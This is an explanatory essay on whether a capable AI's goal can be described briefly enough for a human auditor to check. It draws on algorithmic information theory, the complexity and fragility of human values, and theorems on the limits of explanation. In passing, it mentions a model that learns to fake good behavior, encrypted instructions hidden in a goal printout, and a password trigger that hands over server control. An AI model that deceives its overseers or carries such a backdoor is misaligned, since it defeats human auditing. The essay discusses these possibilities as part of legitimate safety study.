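# The description length of a superhuman AI's goals and what humans can check

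## What it means for a goal to have a length

The description length of a goal is the number of bits it takes to write the goal down exactly in a fixed language. It matters in AI safety because one plan for trusting a very capable AI system is to look inside it, find out what goal it steers toward, and decide whether that goal is acceptable. The plan works only if the goal can be written in a form people can check. Researchers disagree about whether it can, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they count as the goal and what they assume the reader already knows.

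Suppose an AI company gives an outside auditor a complete and correct printout of its newest system's goal, and the auditor must say whether the goal is acceptable. If the printout is a page of plain rules, this is an ordinary job. But the printout might be ten million pages long, or it might be a single line, "maximize quantity 417", where quantity 417 is something the system computes internally in a way nobody has traced. In either of these cases, the auditor may be unable to answer even though the company has hidden nothing.

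A *learned goal* is what a trained system steers toward, which can differ from what its training rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent got a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and 0 for everything else, and in training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin. Its learned goal seemed to be to move right. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for the coin far more reliably. The reward rule was the same in both cases, so nobody could have worked out the learned goal from the rule alone.

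A *world model* is the part of a system that represents how things are and what would follow from its actions. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines it as any approximation of the environment's transition function, the rule that gives the probability of each next state for each action. The paper proves that if an agent can pursue many different goals with a bounded failure rate, an algorithm can recover such a model from the agent's behavior. According to *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026), an agent with a perfect world model could in principle act optimally by a very simple method. It would query the model for the outcome of every possible action and take the action with the best outcome. The agent's goal is whatever determines which outcome counts as best.

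*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) defines an *explanation* of a system as a simpler function that approximates the system's behavior and that people can interpret. The explanation's error can be the average over typical inputs or the worst case over all inputs. An explanation is faithful if a reader can recover the system's actual behavior from it, and completely faithful if it is never wrong.

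### The shortest description

Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at the standard measure of length in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$ and halts. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the example of a string of 10,000 ones. A program can print it by looping 10,000 times, which takes a small fixed piece of code plus about 14 bits to write the number 10,000. A program only slightly longer can print the first 10,000 binary digits of π, even though they look patternless.

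The choice of programming language matters, but only up to a constant. Take the shortest Java program for $x$ and put in front of it a Java translator written in LISP. The result is a LISP description of $x$, longer than the Java one by the size of the translator, whatever $x$ is. The same works in reverse, so

$$|K_1(x) - K_2(x)| \le C,$$

where $C$ depends on the two languages and not on $x$. This is the invariance theorem, and it is much more use for long objects than for short ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that $C$ can be arbitrarily large, since someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for a favored answer and every rival is extremely long. So "this goal is 11 bits long" means little until someone names the language. "This goal is ten billion bits long" would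 survive a switch between any two ordinary languages.

No program can compute $K(x)$ for every $x$. If one could, a second program could use it to search through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. The second program needs some fixed code, say 10,000 bits, plus about 40 bits to state the number one million. It would therefore be a description of about 10,040 bits for a string whose shortest description exceeds a million bits, which is a contradiction.

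We can still find an upper bound by compressing the object with ordinary software and measuring the result. Lower bounds are harder to establish. Chaitin proved that every sound formal system of mathematics has a limit $L$ such that the system cannot prove that any particular string has complexity above $L$. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that $L$ is often no more than a few thousand on typical machines. Leading AI models hold terabytes. If the auditor complains that the printout is too long, the company can honestly reply that it knows of no shorter version, and neither of them can prove that none exists.

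Counting still gives a good reason to expect that most objects have no short description. There are $2^{8000}$ strings of 1,000 bytes. To save 10 bytes, a description must fit in 7,920 bits, and fewer than $2^{7921}$ strings are that short. Each description picks out at most one object, so fewer than 1 in $2^{79}$ of the 1,000-byte strings, about one in 600 billion trillion, can be shortened by even 10 bytes. This argument applies to strings drawn at random, and training does not draw goals at random, so it cannot show that any given system's goal is long. It does rule out a method that would shorten every string.

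The length of a description also depends on what its reader already has. The conditional complexity $K(x \mid y)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ when given $y$ as input, where $y$ itself doesn't count toward the length. As Bédard (2025) remarks in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, the counting argument also holds for any fixed $y$. Background knowledge therefore shortens only the descriptions of things it bears on. It can shorten those almost completely, as when someone sends an encyclopedia in a few bits to a reader who has the same edition.

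Two inequalities follow for a goal $g$ and a world model $w$. One can always describe the world model first and then describe the goal to a reader who now has it, so, up to a constant,

$$K(g) \le K(w) + K(g \mid w).$$

If some procedure $f$ computes the goal $g$ from the whole system $s$, then $K(g) \le K(s) + K(f)$, up to a constant. Even a superhuman system's goal therefore has a maximum length, though for a leading model that maximum could be terabytes.

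### Four lengths that people confuse

Calling a goal short can mean four different things. CoinRun is small enough to show the differences clearly. The sizes below are round numbers assumed for the arithmetic, not measurements of the network that Langosco and colleagues trained.

| What one writes down | What the reader already has | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The training reward | The game's source code | 320 |
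| The learned goal in full | The screen images only | 640,000 |
| The learned goal given the world model | The agent's world model | 11 |
| The whole system | Nothing | 32,000,000 |

The training reward is one line of code, "reward = 10 if agent touches coin else 0". It is 40 characters, or 320 bits, and is this short only because the game's code already defines "agent", "touches" and "coin". The learned goal is "move right". To describe that goal exactly to a reader who has only the pixels, we have to include the whole procedure for working out from an image where the agent is and how far along the level it has come. If 20,000 of the network's weights carry out that procedure, at 32 bits each, the description takes 640,000 bits. A reader who already has the agent's world model needs much less. If that model tracks 1,000 quantities, 10 bits pick out the right one and 1 more specifies whether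 to raise or lower it. Describing the whole system, which has a million weights, takes 32 million bits.

In the toy example, the largest of these figures is about three million times the smallest. A system with a terabyte of weights and a billion internal concepts takes $8 \times 10^{12}$ bits to write out, while picking out one of its concepts takes 30, a difference of eleven orders of magnitude. The view that a good goal must be long (the complexity of value) and the view that a goal can be a short pointer into a world model could both be true of the same system, because the first concerns the goal written out in full and the second concerns its length given the world model.

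None of the four lengths indicates whether the goal is good. In the 11-bit version, "move right" and "move left" differ by a single bit. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes it difficult to infer goals from behavior alone. They split behavior into a reward and a planner, the procedure that turns a reward into actions, and then reverse both. An agent that wants to go right and plans well behaves exactly like an agent that wants to go left and always picks the worst way to do it. The two explanations are about the same length, so preferring shorter explanations doesn't help decide between them. The auditor's printout would have to be based on more than a record of what the system did.

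### Length, running time and intelligibility

The table gives the lengths of particular descriptions, and the shortest possible description of the whole system is probably far shorter. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of estimating how neural networks behave, illustrates this with AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to reproduce the entire network. This short description would do little to help an auditor, who would have to repeat the training run and would end up with the same weights they already had.

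Kolmogorov saw in 1965 that a short program may take too long to run. *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023) traces his remedy, which is to count only the programs that finish within a time limit. $K^t(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ within $t$ steps. For any computable time limit, there are strings of $n$ bits with $K(x)$ of only about $\log n$ and $K^t(x)$ of at least $n$. The paper also reports an example that Leonard Adleman gave in 1979. The number $2^{136}+1$ has a short description and is easy to compute from it. Its largest prime factor also has a short description, "the largest prime factor of $2^{136}+1$", but computing the digits requires factoring, which was a great deal of work on the computers of the time.

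Rao treats $K$ as a measure of the mental resources someone needs to understand a function. That seems wrong in both directions, because a short description can be hard to understand and a long one easy. Suppose half of the auditor's printout is a table of random numbers that the system uses to break ties. The table is incompressible, but one sentence can explain its purpose. Or suppose the printout lists a million valves and the pressure at which each should close. Checking the list would be slow, but an engineer can check each line without reading the others.

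In the other direction, Bédard describes programs a few lines long that search for a counterexample to a famous conjecture and halt if they find one. A goal could read "do as the owners ask until this search succeeds, then stop obeying", where the search is for whole numbers that would refute Fermat's last theorem. This goal is harmless because Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s that the search never succeeds, but an auditor reading the same few lines in 1980 would have had no way of knowing that. Fast programs can be baffling too. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, 2014) cites Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule, as an example of how short, fast programs can behave in extremely complicated ways. The view that some computations have no shortcut starts from cases like this.

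For the random table, at least, there is a formal answer. $K(x)$ entangles meaningful structure with randomness, as *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) puts it, and *sophistication* separates them. The idea goes back to Kolmogorov, and Moshe Koppel gave it its name in the 1980s. One describes $x$ in two parts: first a set $S$ of strings that share $x$'s pattern, then the position of $x$ within $S$, which takes $\log_2 |S|$ bits. The sophistication of $x$ is the smallest $K(S)$ for which the two parts together come within a small allowance $c$ of the shortest description:

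$$K(S) + \log_2 |S| \le K(x) + c.$$

If a coin that lands heads two times in three is tossed 8,000 times, it takes about 13 bits to record how many heads came up, and about 7,340 more to specify which of the sequences with that many heads occurred. Only the 13 bits, plus a little fixed code, count as structure. Vitányi's *Meaningful Information* gives an example from astronomy. In a record of planetary positions, the law of gravity is the structure and the measurement error is the rest.

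The random table has a sophistication near zero, as it should. Sophistication is less useful for the valves. If the pressures follow no pattern, they also count as noise, even though every one might matter to somebody living downstream. Sophistication also can't flag the Fermat program, because it never exceeds $K$ by more than a constant, and the program's $K$ is small.

Sophistication is also uncomputable, like $K$, and Aaronson and colleagues note that a slight increase in $c$ can make it drop from nearly the full length of the string to almost nothing. They also show that the output of any short program with random inputs almost certainly has low sophistication. AlphaZero is the output of such a program, so by this measure it would contain almost no structure, even though it beats every human player. The measure therefore doesn't seem to capture what an auditor needs to know.

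Finzi and colleagues fix this by limiting the reader's computing time. Among all programs that run within a time $T$ and assign probabilities to the data, they choose the one that minimizes its own length plus the expected number of bits still needed to specify the data. The length of that program is the structured part, which they call *epiplexity*, and the remaining bits are the random part. The split between the two therefore depends on how much computing the reader can do. The output of a good pseudorandom generator comes from a short program and a short seed, but it is almost entirely random to any reader limited to feasible computation. So is an encrypted message to a reader without the key. A block of the auditor's printout that looks like random tie-breaking numbers may therefore be either random numbers or encrypted instructions whose key is printed several million pages later.

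## The view that a good goal must be long

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has long argued that a good goal cannot be short. In *Complexity of value*, he considers an AI that must do the right things "without further looking at humans", so its goal must be complete when its designers finish building it. He concludes that this goal would need high Kolmogorov complexity, and that any simple goal people propose is almost certainly wrong. If he is right, a company that built a good system of this kind would hand the auditor a long printout.

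The thesis doesn't cover goals like "do what these people want", where the system must get the details from humans. Yudkowsky also excludes short descriptions that nobody could or should use. For example, a tiny program might pick out good outcomes by re-running whole evolutionary histories until a species much like ours appeared, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species on the way. The length he has in mind is therefore closer to the time-limited $K^t$ than to plain $K$.

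Yudkowsky starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including life, health, pleasure, truth, beauty, friendship, fairness, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. He argues that shortening the list by treating some items as means to others, such as dropping freedom because it tends to make people happier, works only for an AI with weak influence. A powerful AI that cared only about happiness would have better options than freedom, such as a vast number of brains set to maximum happiness.

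Yudkowsky contrasts values with factual reasoning, which seems to have a simple core of preferring simpler hypotheses and those that fit the evidence. Evolution selected our ancestors for finding fruit and avoiding snakes, and their descendants worked out general relativity. He doesn't expect ethics to generalize as well. An AI trained to act well on three kinds of problem may act badly on a fourth, because the fourth can depend on something people care about that never came up in the other three. He adds that if an AI started giving correct moral answers to everything, we should suspect that it had learned to say whatever makes its programmers trust it.

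Three narrower claims would together imply the thesis. The first, *intrinsic complexity*, is that what we value consists of many independent facts. Yudkowsky imagines designers explaining "worthwhile happiness" to an AI, which first proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs receiving high rewards. After some correction it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure center, and after more, a person living in a simulation. Each time, the designers have to tell it something that didn't follow from what they said before.

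*Incompressibility* is the claim that no principle will make the description of those facts much shorter. Yudkowsky supports it with the counting argument about 1,000-byte strings, but that argument applies only to random strings, and human values came from evolution, upbringing and culture. Failed attempts to find such a principle seem like better evidence. Jeremy Bentham tried to reduce all value to pleasure, and Jürgen Schmidhuber tried to reduce it to the compression of sensory data. Yudkowsky counts both attempts as failures.

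*Fragility* is the claim that a slightly wrong definition can lose most of the value. If 1,000 bytes define worthwhile happiness exactly, an AI with 950 of them might achieve 0% of the value rather than 95%, because the missing 50 bytes could be the part that requires somebody to be conscious of the happiness.

### From "long" to "too long to check"

Yudkowsky's 1,000 bytes are an illustration, not an estimate, but a goal of that length would be easy to read. A thousand characters of English is about 170 words, which an auditor can read in a minute or two. A perfectly compressed version would look like noise, so the auditor would want a longer and plainer one, but even that might be only a few pages. For real values, Yudkowsky gives only a minimum size, saying that Frankena's list won't fit in one page of Python code. This leaves a gap in the argument, because concluding that real values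 are too long to audit requires either a much larger number or the claim that value is fragile.

Fragility does make even a short goal hard to check. Suppose the 1,000 bytes consist of 20 clauses of 50 bytes, each describing one good thing, and let $s_i$ run from 0 to 1 according to how much of the $i$-th thing the future contains. Two simple ways to combine them are

$$U_{\text{sum}} = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} s_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad U_{\text{product}} = \prod_{i=1}^{20} s_i .$$

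If one clause is deleted, the AI may fully achieve the other 19 and put no resources into the missing one. The result is then worth 95% of the maximum if value is a sum, but nothing if it is a product.

Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* gives three cases in which human values seem to combine like factors in a product, so that omitting one removes most of the total value. An AI without our dislike of repetition might replay one perfect experience forever. An AI that valued the feeling of discovery or friendship, but not actual discovery or friendship, would produce only the feelings. An AI that valued everything except experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky grants that not every omission would be this bad, so human values are presumably a mixture of a product and a sum.

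In all three cases, the auditor would have to notice something missing from the page. They could read the 950-byte version, agree with every line and approve it. To notice the gap, they would need an independent list of everything a good goal must contain, and nobody has one. Even with such a list, a spot check would probably miss the gap. If a good goal needs 1,000 clauses and the printout lacks one, an auditor who looks for 100 clauses chosen at random has a 10% chance of picking the missing one.

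### Attempts at a number

Some people have tried to bound the description length of human values by the length of the human genome, since evolution had to fit whatever is innate into it. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which at 2 bits each makes 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik treat this as the maximum conceivable in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (2022). They think the true figure is probably far lower, because much of the sequence is partly random and would differ if evolution ran again under the same conditions.

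Ordinary compression software does not show how much lower the true length is. *Data compression for sequencing data* notes that general-purpose compressors often do worse on a single genome than the plain 2-bit code. *ReCoil* describes one person's genome taking up 4 megabytes, but that length is conditional on the reader already having a reference genome and databases of common variations. In 2007 Yudkowsky argued from mutation rates that selection could maintain at most 25 megabytes of meaningful DNA in mammals, but computer simulations contradicted the argument. He had assumed that each death removes one harmful mutation from the population, when a single death can remove several.

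Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to learn about AI, looks only at the innate drives. Many of them are in the hypothalamus, which makes up about 0.3% of the brain's volume, and work like simple program rules. One rule is that an undernourished animal should tolerate more pain, because finding food is more urgent than tending an injury. Byrnes guesses, with low confidence, that a fairly complete account of the human hypothalamus would take a few thousand lines of informal code. At 40 characters a line, 3,000 lines come to 120 kilobytes. This estimate leaves out the brainstem, which has its own innate rules. It also assumes the reader knows what "undernourished" means, much as the one-line CoinRun reward relied on the game's source code.

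Language models also provide an upper bound on how long a good goal must be. In the discussion of a 2026 essay, *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, one participant points out that models with 8 billion parameters have a decent grasp of what people call good. At one byte per parameter, such a model takes up 8 gigabytes, most of which must be about other things.

| What the figure measures | Size | Pages of 3,000 characters | Problem |
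|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's minimum | over 3 KB | over 1 | No upper limit |
| Innate drives in the hypothalamus | 120 KB | 40 | Omits everything learned |
| The human genome | at most 750 MB | 250,000 | Omits everything learned, includes the rest of the body |
| A small language model | at most 8 GB | 2.7 million | Only approximates values, includes all its other knowledge |

An auditor could read 40 pages in an afternoon and could never read 2.7 million, so these figures leave the question open. The two in the middle also measure the wrong thing. They concern what generates a person's values, and the alignment researcher John Wentworth points out that the complexity thesis is about the values themselves. A short generator can take in a lifetime of data and produce long values. If $d$ is the genome and $e$ is everything a person has experienced, the best we can say about that person's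 values $v$ is that, up to a constant,

$$K(v) \le K(d) + K(e).$$

By the age of 30, a person has been awake for about 630 million seconds. If they took in a million bits per second, a rate assumed here only for scale, $e$ could reach 79 terabytes, about 100,000 times the size of the genome. Nobody thinks values are that long, since most experiences don't change them, but the genome's size clearly can't serve as the upper bound.

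The distinction between values and generators could also help designers. Wentworth suggests that if researchers could identify the relatively simple generators, they could give an AI similar data and let it reconstruct human values, to within the ordinary variation between people. The auditor would then need to check both the short generator and what it produced from the data.

### How much small errors matter

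Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, doubts that values are as fragile as Yudkowsky's examples suggest, in which a person writes a definition by hand and forgets something like boredom or consciousness. Grace compares this to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A machine learning system that has studied many faces does not make that kind of mistake, and its imperfect idea of a face is usually still very facelike. She also thinks the argument assumes that one AI takes over suddenly and keeps its original values forever. If AI systems gain influence gradually and people can keep correcting them, the outcome depends on whether people correct them faster than their influence grows.

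The face analogy may fail under strong optimization. When researchers adjust an image solely to make some part of an image classifier respond as strongly as possible, they tend to get noisy patterns that don't look like anything. A network can be right about ordinary faces and still be badly wrong about which image is the most facelike. A powerful AI's situation resembles the search for the most facelike image, because it would be looking for the outcome that ranks highest under its goal. If a system had learned in training to fake good behavior, nothing would have kept its real goal close to the intended one, so there would be no reason to expect the error to be small.

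Wentworth's main objection is that "a small error" has no meaning until someone says how to measure the distance between goals. Two goals that seem close to a person may be far apart in the AI's internal representation, and vice versa. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that machine learning is good at learning such measures, and predicted that networks with rich enough data will have roughly our concept of a tree. Wentworth agreed about trees but did not expect the same for values, and asked how anyone would check. Shah was predicting what will happen, while Wentworth thought a prediction nobody can verify is useless for safety. Wentworth's question is the relevant one for the auditor, who could have said without the printout that things would probably turn out fine.

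Alex Turner, who reviewed the exchange, thinks people were arguing about different things. Fragility is how sensitive an outcome is to a change, so a claim about fragility has to specify the change and the kind of system. He cites a case in which value is not fragile. If the written reward is wrong by at most $\epsilon$ in every situation, an AI that optimizes it perfectly loses at most $2\epsilon$ per time step. This is because, at worst, the AI overrates its chosen option by $\epsilon$ and underrates the best one by $\epsilon$.

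This helps explain how 50 bytes can matter so much. Removing the clause about consciousness is a 5% error in bytes, but the goal then gives a perfect score to a universe with no conscious beings, so $\epsilon$ is about as large as it can be. The number of bytes an auditor has checked is thus a poor guide to how much of the value is safe. The largest error anywhere would be a better guide, but it is much harder to find.

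### Whether language models already supply the goal

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that progress in language models should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He accepts that they always expected a very capable AI to understand human values, but says they also expected trouble with a separate task, producing an explicit function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. They gave the complexity of value as a main reason. GPT-4, then OpenAI's current model, answered ethical questions sensibly and usually did what people meant. Developers could also query it and read its answers. Barnett concludes that they were close to having such a function, although nobody had written it by hand.

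Barnett considers the objection that ordinary human judgment is too low a standard, and answers it with an old essay by Yudkowsky. In the essay, someone wishes for their mother to be out of a burning building, and a genie grants the wish by throwing her out. Yudkowsky wrote that the judgments a person would make are complex taken together, and that "just because this complexity is finite does not make it small". Barnett takes this to mean that the problem was to capture the judgments people actually make, and he thinks GPT-4 came close to doing so.

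Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He said the hard part is getting something into an AI's preferences rather than its predictions. Length matters there because training has to get more exactly right for a long goal than for a one-bit goal. One commenter suggested that the goal was now very short, since a program could call GPT and ask it what is good. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, answered that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is just as short, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others found the comparison unfair, because a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model could be part of the system and share its knowledge of the situation.

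In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett grants that GPT-4's ethics might be fake but finds it more plausible that its good behavior generalizes in the natural way. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) makes the stronger claim that people can now convey both their meaning and their preferences to a computer, which they couldn't do ten years earlier. But if a model that knows our values without sharing them also has a reason to give good answers, its answers won't distinguish it from a model that does share them. Examining a system's internals is meant to tell the two apart.

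Part of the dispute comes from two meanings of "human values". The term can mean what people say they value when asked, or what they would conclude after long and careful reflection under ideal conditions, which is closer to what MIRI has in mind. A language model gives decent access to what people say, but nobody knows how long a description of their conclusions after such reflection would be.

Barnett's function could help the auditor even if MIRI is right about caring. If a trusted model rates outcomes about as well as a person does, the auditor can use both the model and the printed goal to rate thousands of scenarios and look at where the ratings differ. This would catch gross errors without anyone reading the whole goal. It would work least well on strange scenarios, such as a universe with no conscious beings, where a missing clause would matter most and the model's judgment has been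 tested least.

### The bottleneck argument

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* presents the opposite case, that human values must be simple in an important sense or nobody could learn them. It proposes that evolution squeezed human motivation through a few narrow channels, so that small genetic changes could alter behavior. Values that have passed through so few channels should be easier to infer. The support for this is a calculation about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system works out a goal by watching an expert pursue it. The calculation uses a bound by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, by which it is enough to watch $m$ demonstrations if

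$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of features that the goal depends on, $\epsilon$ is the tolerated error and $\delta$ the chance of failure. The discount factor $\gamma$ determines how far ahead the expert plans. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound gives these numbers of demonstrations:

| Planning horizon | $k = 10$ | $k = 1{,}000$ |
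|---|---|---|
| About 10 steps ($\gamma = 0.9$) | 1.2 million | 210 million |
| About 100 steps ($\gamma = 0.99$) | 120 million | 21 billion |

Going from 1,000 features to 10 reduces the number of demonstrations by a factor of about 180. The essay treats 20 billion demonstrations as hopeless and the smaller number as possibly manageable. As a test, it suggests that if $k$ is about 10, our ability to predict someone's value judgments should stop improving much after roughly 150 pairwise comparisons.

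The calculation shows less than the essay claims. The bound gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, but a better method might need far fewer, so it doesn't show that at least 20 billion are necessary. The bound also assumes that the learner already has the $k$ features and only has to find their weights. A thousand weights at 16 bits each take 2,000 bytes, less than a page. Even the supposedly hopeless values are short by this measure, because it leaves out the features, which hold all the length.

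A commenter makes the same point about the essay's evidence from language models, in which a few internal directions account for much of a model's moral behavior. A model probably also has only one or a few directions for "elephant", but one couldn't explain elephants to an alien with a single number, because the direction depends on everything else the model knows. In the earlier notation, the essay is about $K(g \mid w)$, while the complexity thesis is about $K(g)$. A defender replies that the rest of the model is finite too, so the description of each direction can be long but not arbitrarily long.

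The commenter also doubts that the bottleneck limits the values at all, because a simple reward can train complicated values into a person or an AI if the data are complicated. On this view, human values are not especially simple, but they don't fill the brain's spare capacity either. The essay's author concedes that an AI may have no such bottleneck, in which case its values might be harder to infer than ours.

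### What a bad goal would look like

The auditor also has to recognize bad goals. The standard example is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. *Value is Fragile* presents a universe tiled with paperclips as the typical result if human values don't shape the future. Written in full, the paperclip goal would have to define a paperclip, but it would still be much shorter than Frankena's list. If all bad goals were this short, the complexity thesis would make the auditor's work easier, because they could reject any goal that was short when written in full, without having to understand it.

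Bad goals can also be long. The 950-byte definition is bad and nearly as long as the good one. A system trained with a simple reward on rich data might also develop many different drives, as humans did. Evolution selected only for reproduction, but it gave people love, curiosity, a dislike of boredom and many other drives that they now follow for their own sake, even when doing so doesn't lead to reproduction. An AI with a comparable history might value tidy code, approval, finished tasks and thousands of unnamed things. Its goals would be as hard to describe as those of a good system, so length would no longer help the auditor tell the two apart.

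The arguments above don't settle whether a wrong goal is more likely to be simple or a tangle. CoinRun's "move right" was a simple wrong goal for a system with the right world model, but the commenter's point about rich data suggests that more capable systems could have messier ones. A tangle would be harder to audit. If the printout lists 10,000 drives and one is plainly dangerous, the auditor can stop on finding it. But each drive might be harmless alone and dangerous in combination with another, such as a liking for approval and an ability to manufacture it. The auditor would then have about 50 million pairs to check, plus any larger combinations.

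## The view that a capable system is too complex to explain faithfully

The complexity of value concerns what a good goal must contain. Another argument for pessimism concerns the whole system. According to this argument, a system that performs well in a complicated world must itself be complicated, so any account of it short enough for people to read must get something wrong. An auditor would then have the same trouble with good systems as with bad ones. Several theorems support versions of this argument, though each proves less than it first seems to.

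### Predicting complex sequences

An early version of this view appears in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006). Legg studied programs that read a sequence of bits and guess the next one. A program learns a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on. Legg proved that a program able to learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$ must itself have a complexity of at least about $n$.

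For any predictor $p$, the proof builds a sequence $\omega$ in which each bit is the opposite of what $p$ guesses from the bits before it, so $p$ gets every bit wrong. A program for $\omega$ needs only $p$ and a few extra lines, so $K(\omega) \le K(p)$ up to a constant. If $p$ learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$, then $\omega$ must be more complex than $n$, and so must $p$, again up to a constant.

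Simple predictors can learn many very complex sequences, so the theorem does not rule out a capable AI system simple enough to understand, although some people think it does. One of Legg's examples of such a sequence is a long random string followed by zeros forever. A predictor that always guesses 0 does badly on the random part and is right from then on.

Legg also shows that one short predictor learns every sequence whose first $n$ bits some program can produce in fewer than $2^n$ steps. For the first thousand bits, that allows $2^{1000}$ steps, more than any physical computer could run. So no real computer could generate the sequences that require a long predictor. The short predictor is useless in practice, since it runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps before each guess. Legg notes that the original theorem still holds if complexity accounts for running time, so a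 very general predictor has to be long or slow. Real AI systems have to be fast, which may be part of why they are long.

The theorem also concerns the predictor's description length before it has seen any data. A short learning program can end up in a very long state after training, as AlphaZero did, and the auditor has to understand that state.

Legg also proved that, for any consistent formal system that can express claims about what predictors learn, there is some $m$ such that, for $n$ above $m$, nobody can prove in that system that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$, even though such predictors exist. He puts $m$ at around 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and programming language. The theorem rules out proofs of very general ability, but not of narrower claims, such as that a particular system never sends a certain command.

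### The complexity gap

Rao's theorems are about explanations themselves. Rao counts an explanation $g$ of a system $f$ as interpretable at level $k$ if $K(g) \le k$, and defines the smallest error that any such explanation can achieve as

$$\varepsilon_f(k) = \min_{K(g) \le k} \mathcal{E}(f, g),$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is either the average or the worst-case error. The *complexity gap theorem* then states that if $K(g)$ is smaller than $K(f)$ by more than a constant, $g$ and $f$ differ on at least one input.

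This follows almost immediately from the definition of $K$. If $g$ agreed with $f$ on every input, they would be the same function. The shortest program for $g$ would then also be a program for $f$, and it would be shorter than the shortest program for $f$.

An error about a single input may or may not matter, depending on what the system does with that input. Suppose a system follows one page of rules on every input except a random password of 10,000 bits, to which it replies "hello". An exact account has to include the password, so it takes at least about 10,000 bits. The page of rules is wrong about only one input, and an auditor could safely ignore the error. The theorem applies equally to a system that instead gives control of the company's servers to whoever types the password. The page would still be wrong about only one input, but the auditor would need to know about it.

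Rao also claims, in a lemma, that any explanation shorter than $K(f)$ has a positive average error over the inputs that occur in practice. This is false when some inputs never occur. Suppose a system has two million possible inputs, but only the first million occur. It answers "no" to all of those, and its answers to the other million are random bits. An exact description takes about a million bits, while "always answers no" takes a few bytes and is right on every input that occurs. In the proof, Rao starts from a simpler function that agrees with $f$ on the inputs that occur. Rao then assumes that correcting this function on the remaining inputs still gives a description shorter than $K(f)$, but in this example the corrections alone take about a million bits.

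Most possible inputs to a language model never occur. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about $10^{4699}$ possible prompts of 1,000 pieces. If eight billion people each sent a thousand prompts a day for a century, the model would receive fewer than $10^{18}$. An explanation could be right about every prompt the model received and still be far shorter than $K(f)$. Rao concludes that no regulation can secure unrestricted capabilities, explanations that people can interpret and negligible error together. The gap theorem doesn't support that conclusion if the error only has to be negligible on the inputs a system will actually receive.

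The auditor does have to know what those inputs will be. In CoinRun, "it goes to the coin" accurately explained the agent's behavior until the researchers moved the coin.

Short explanations do worse on functions with no structure. If coin tosses decide all 1,048,576 answers of a yes-or-no function of 20 bits, a counting argument shows that any explanation up to about 18% as long as the full table of answers, or about 189,000 bits, will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. Rao argues that the same is true of any explanation even slightly shorter than the table, but the proof fails for explanations nearly as long as the table. Trained networks do well by picking up regularities, so a random function is closer to a worst case than a typical one.

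Rao is more hopeful about local explanations, which only have to be accurate near one input. Suppose a system takes ten numbers between 0 and 1, and its output never changes by more than the distance the input moves. To explain it everywhere to within 0.1, one can divide the inputs into a grid and record one output for each cell. This takes 16 cells along each of the ten dimensions, or about 1.1 trillion in total. A system with a simple formula would need far less, but one without might need roughly the full grid. But within a distance of 0.1 from a given input, the output can't change by more than 0.1, so a single number is enough for a local explanation.

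Rao states that local explanations stay almost as short over wider neighborhoods. To prove this, Rao assumes that a program can return the right value for each small region without storing the values, which isn't true in general. Where the result holds, it helps the auditor understand why the system acted as it did in one case, but is little help with very different cases.

### Adding performance to the argument

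Rao's gap theorem applies to useless systems as well as capable ones. In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) try to show that good performance makes a faithful explanation long. They argue that four things cannot all be true: the environment is complex, the system performs well in it, the explanation is completely faithful, and the explanation is short enough for people to interpret.

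In their setup, the environment produces an input $x$ and a correct output $y$, and the system gives each possible output a probability $Q(y \mid x)$. They measure performance by log-perplexity, $-\log_2 Q(y \mid x)$, which is 0 bits if the system is certain of the correct output, 1 bit if it gives that output a probability of one half, and about 10 bits if the probability is one in a thousand. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to compute the system's probabilities to any precision.

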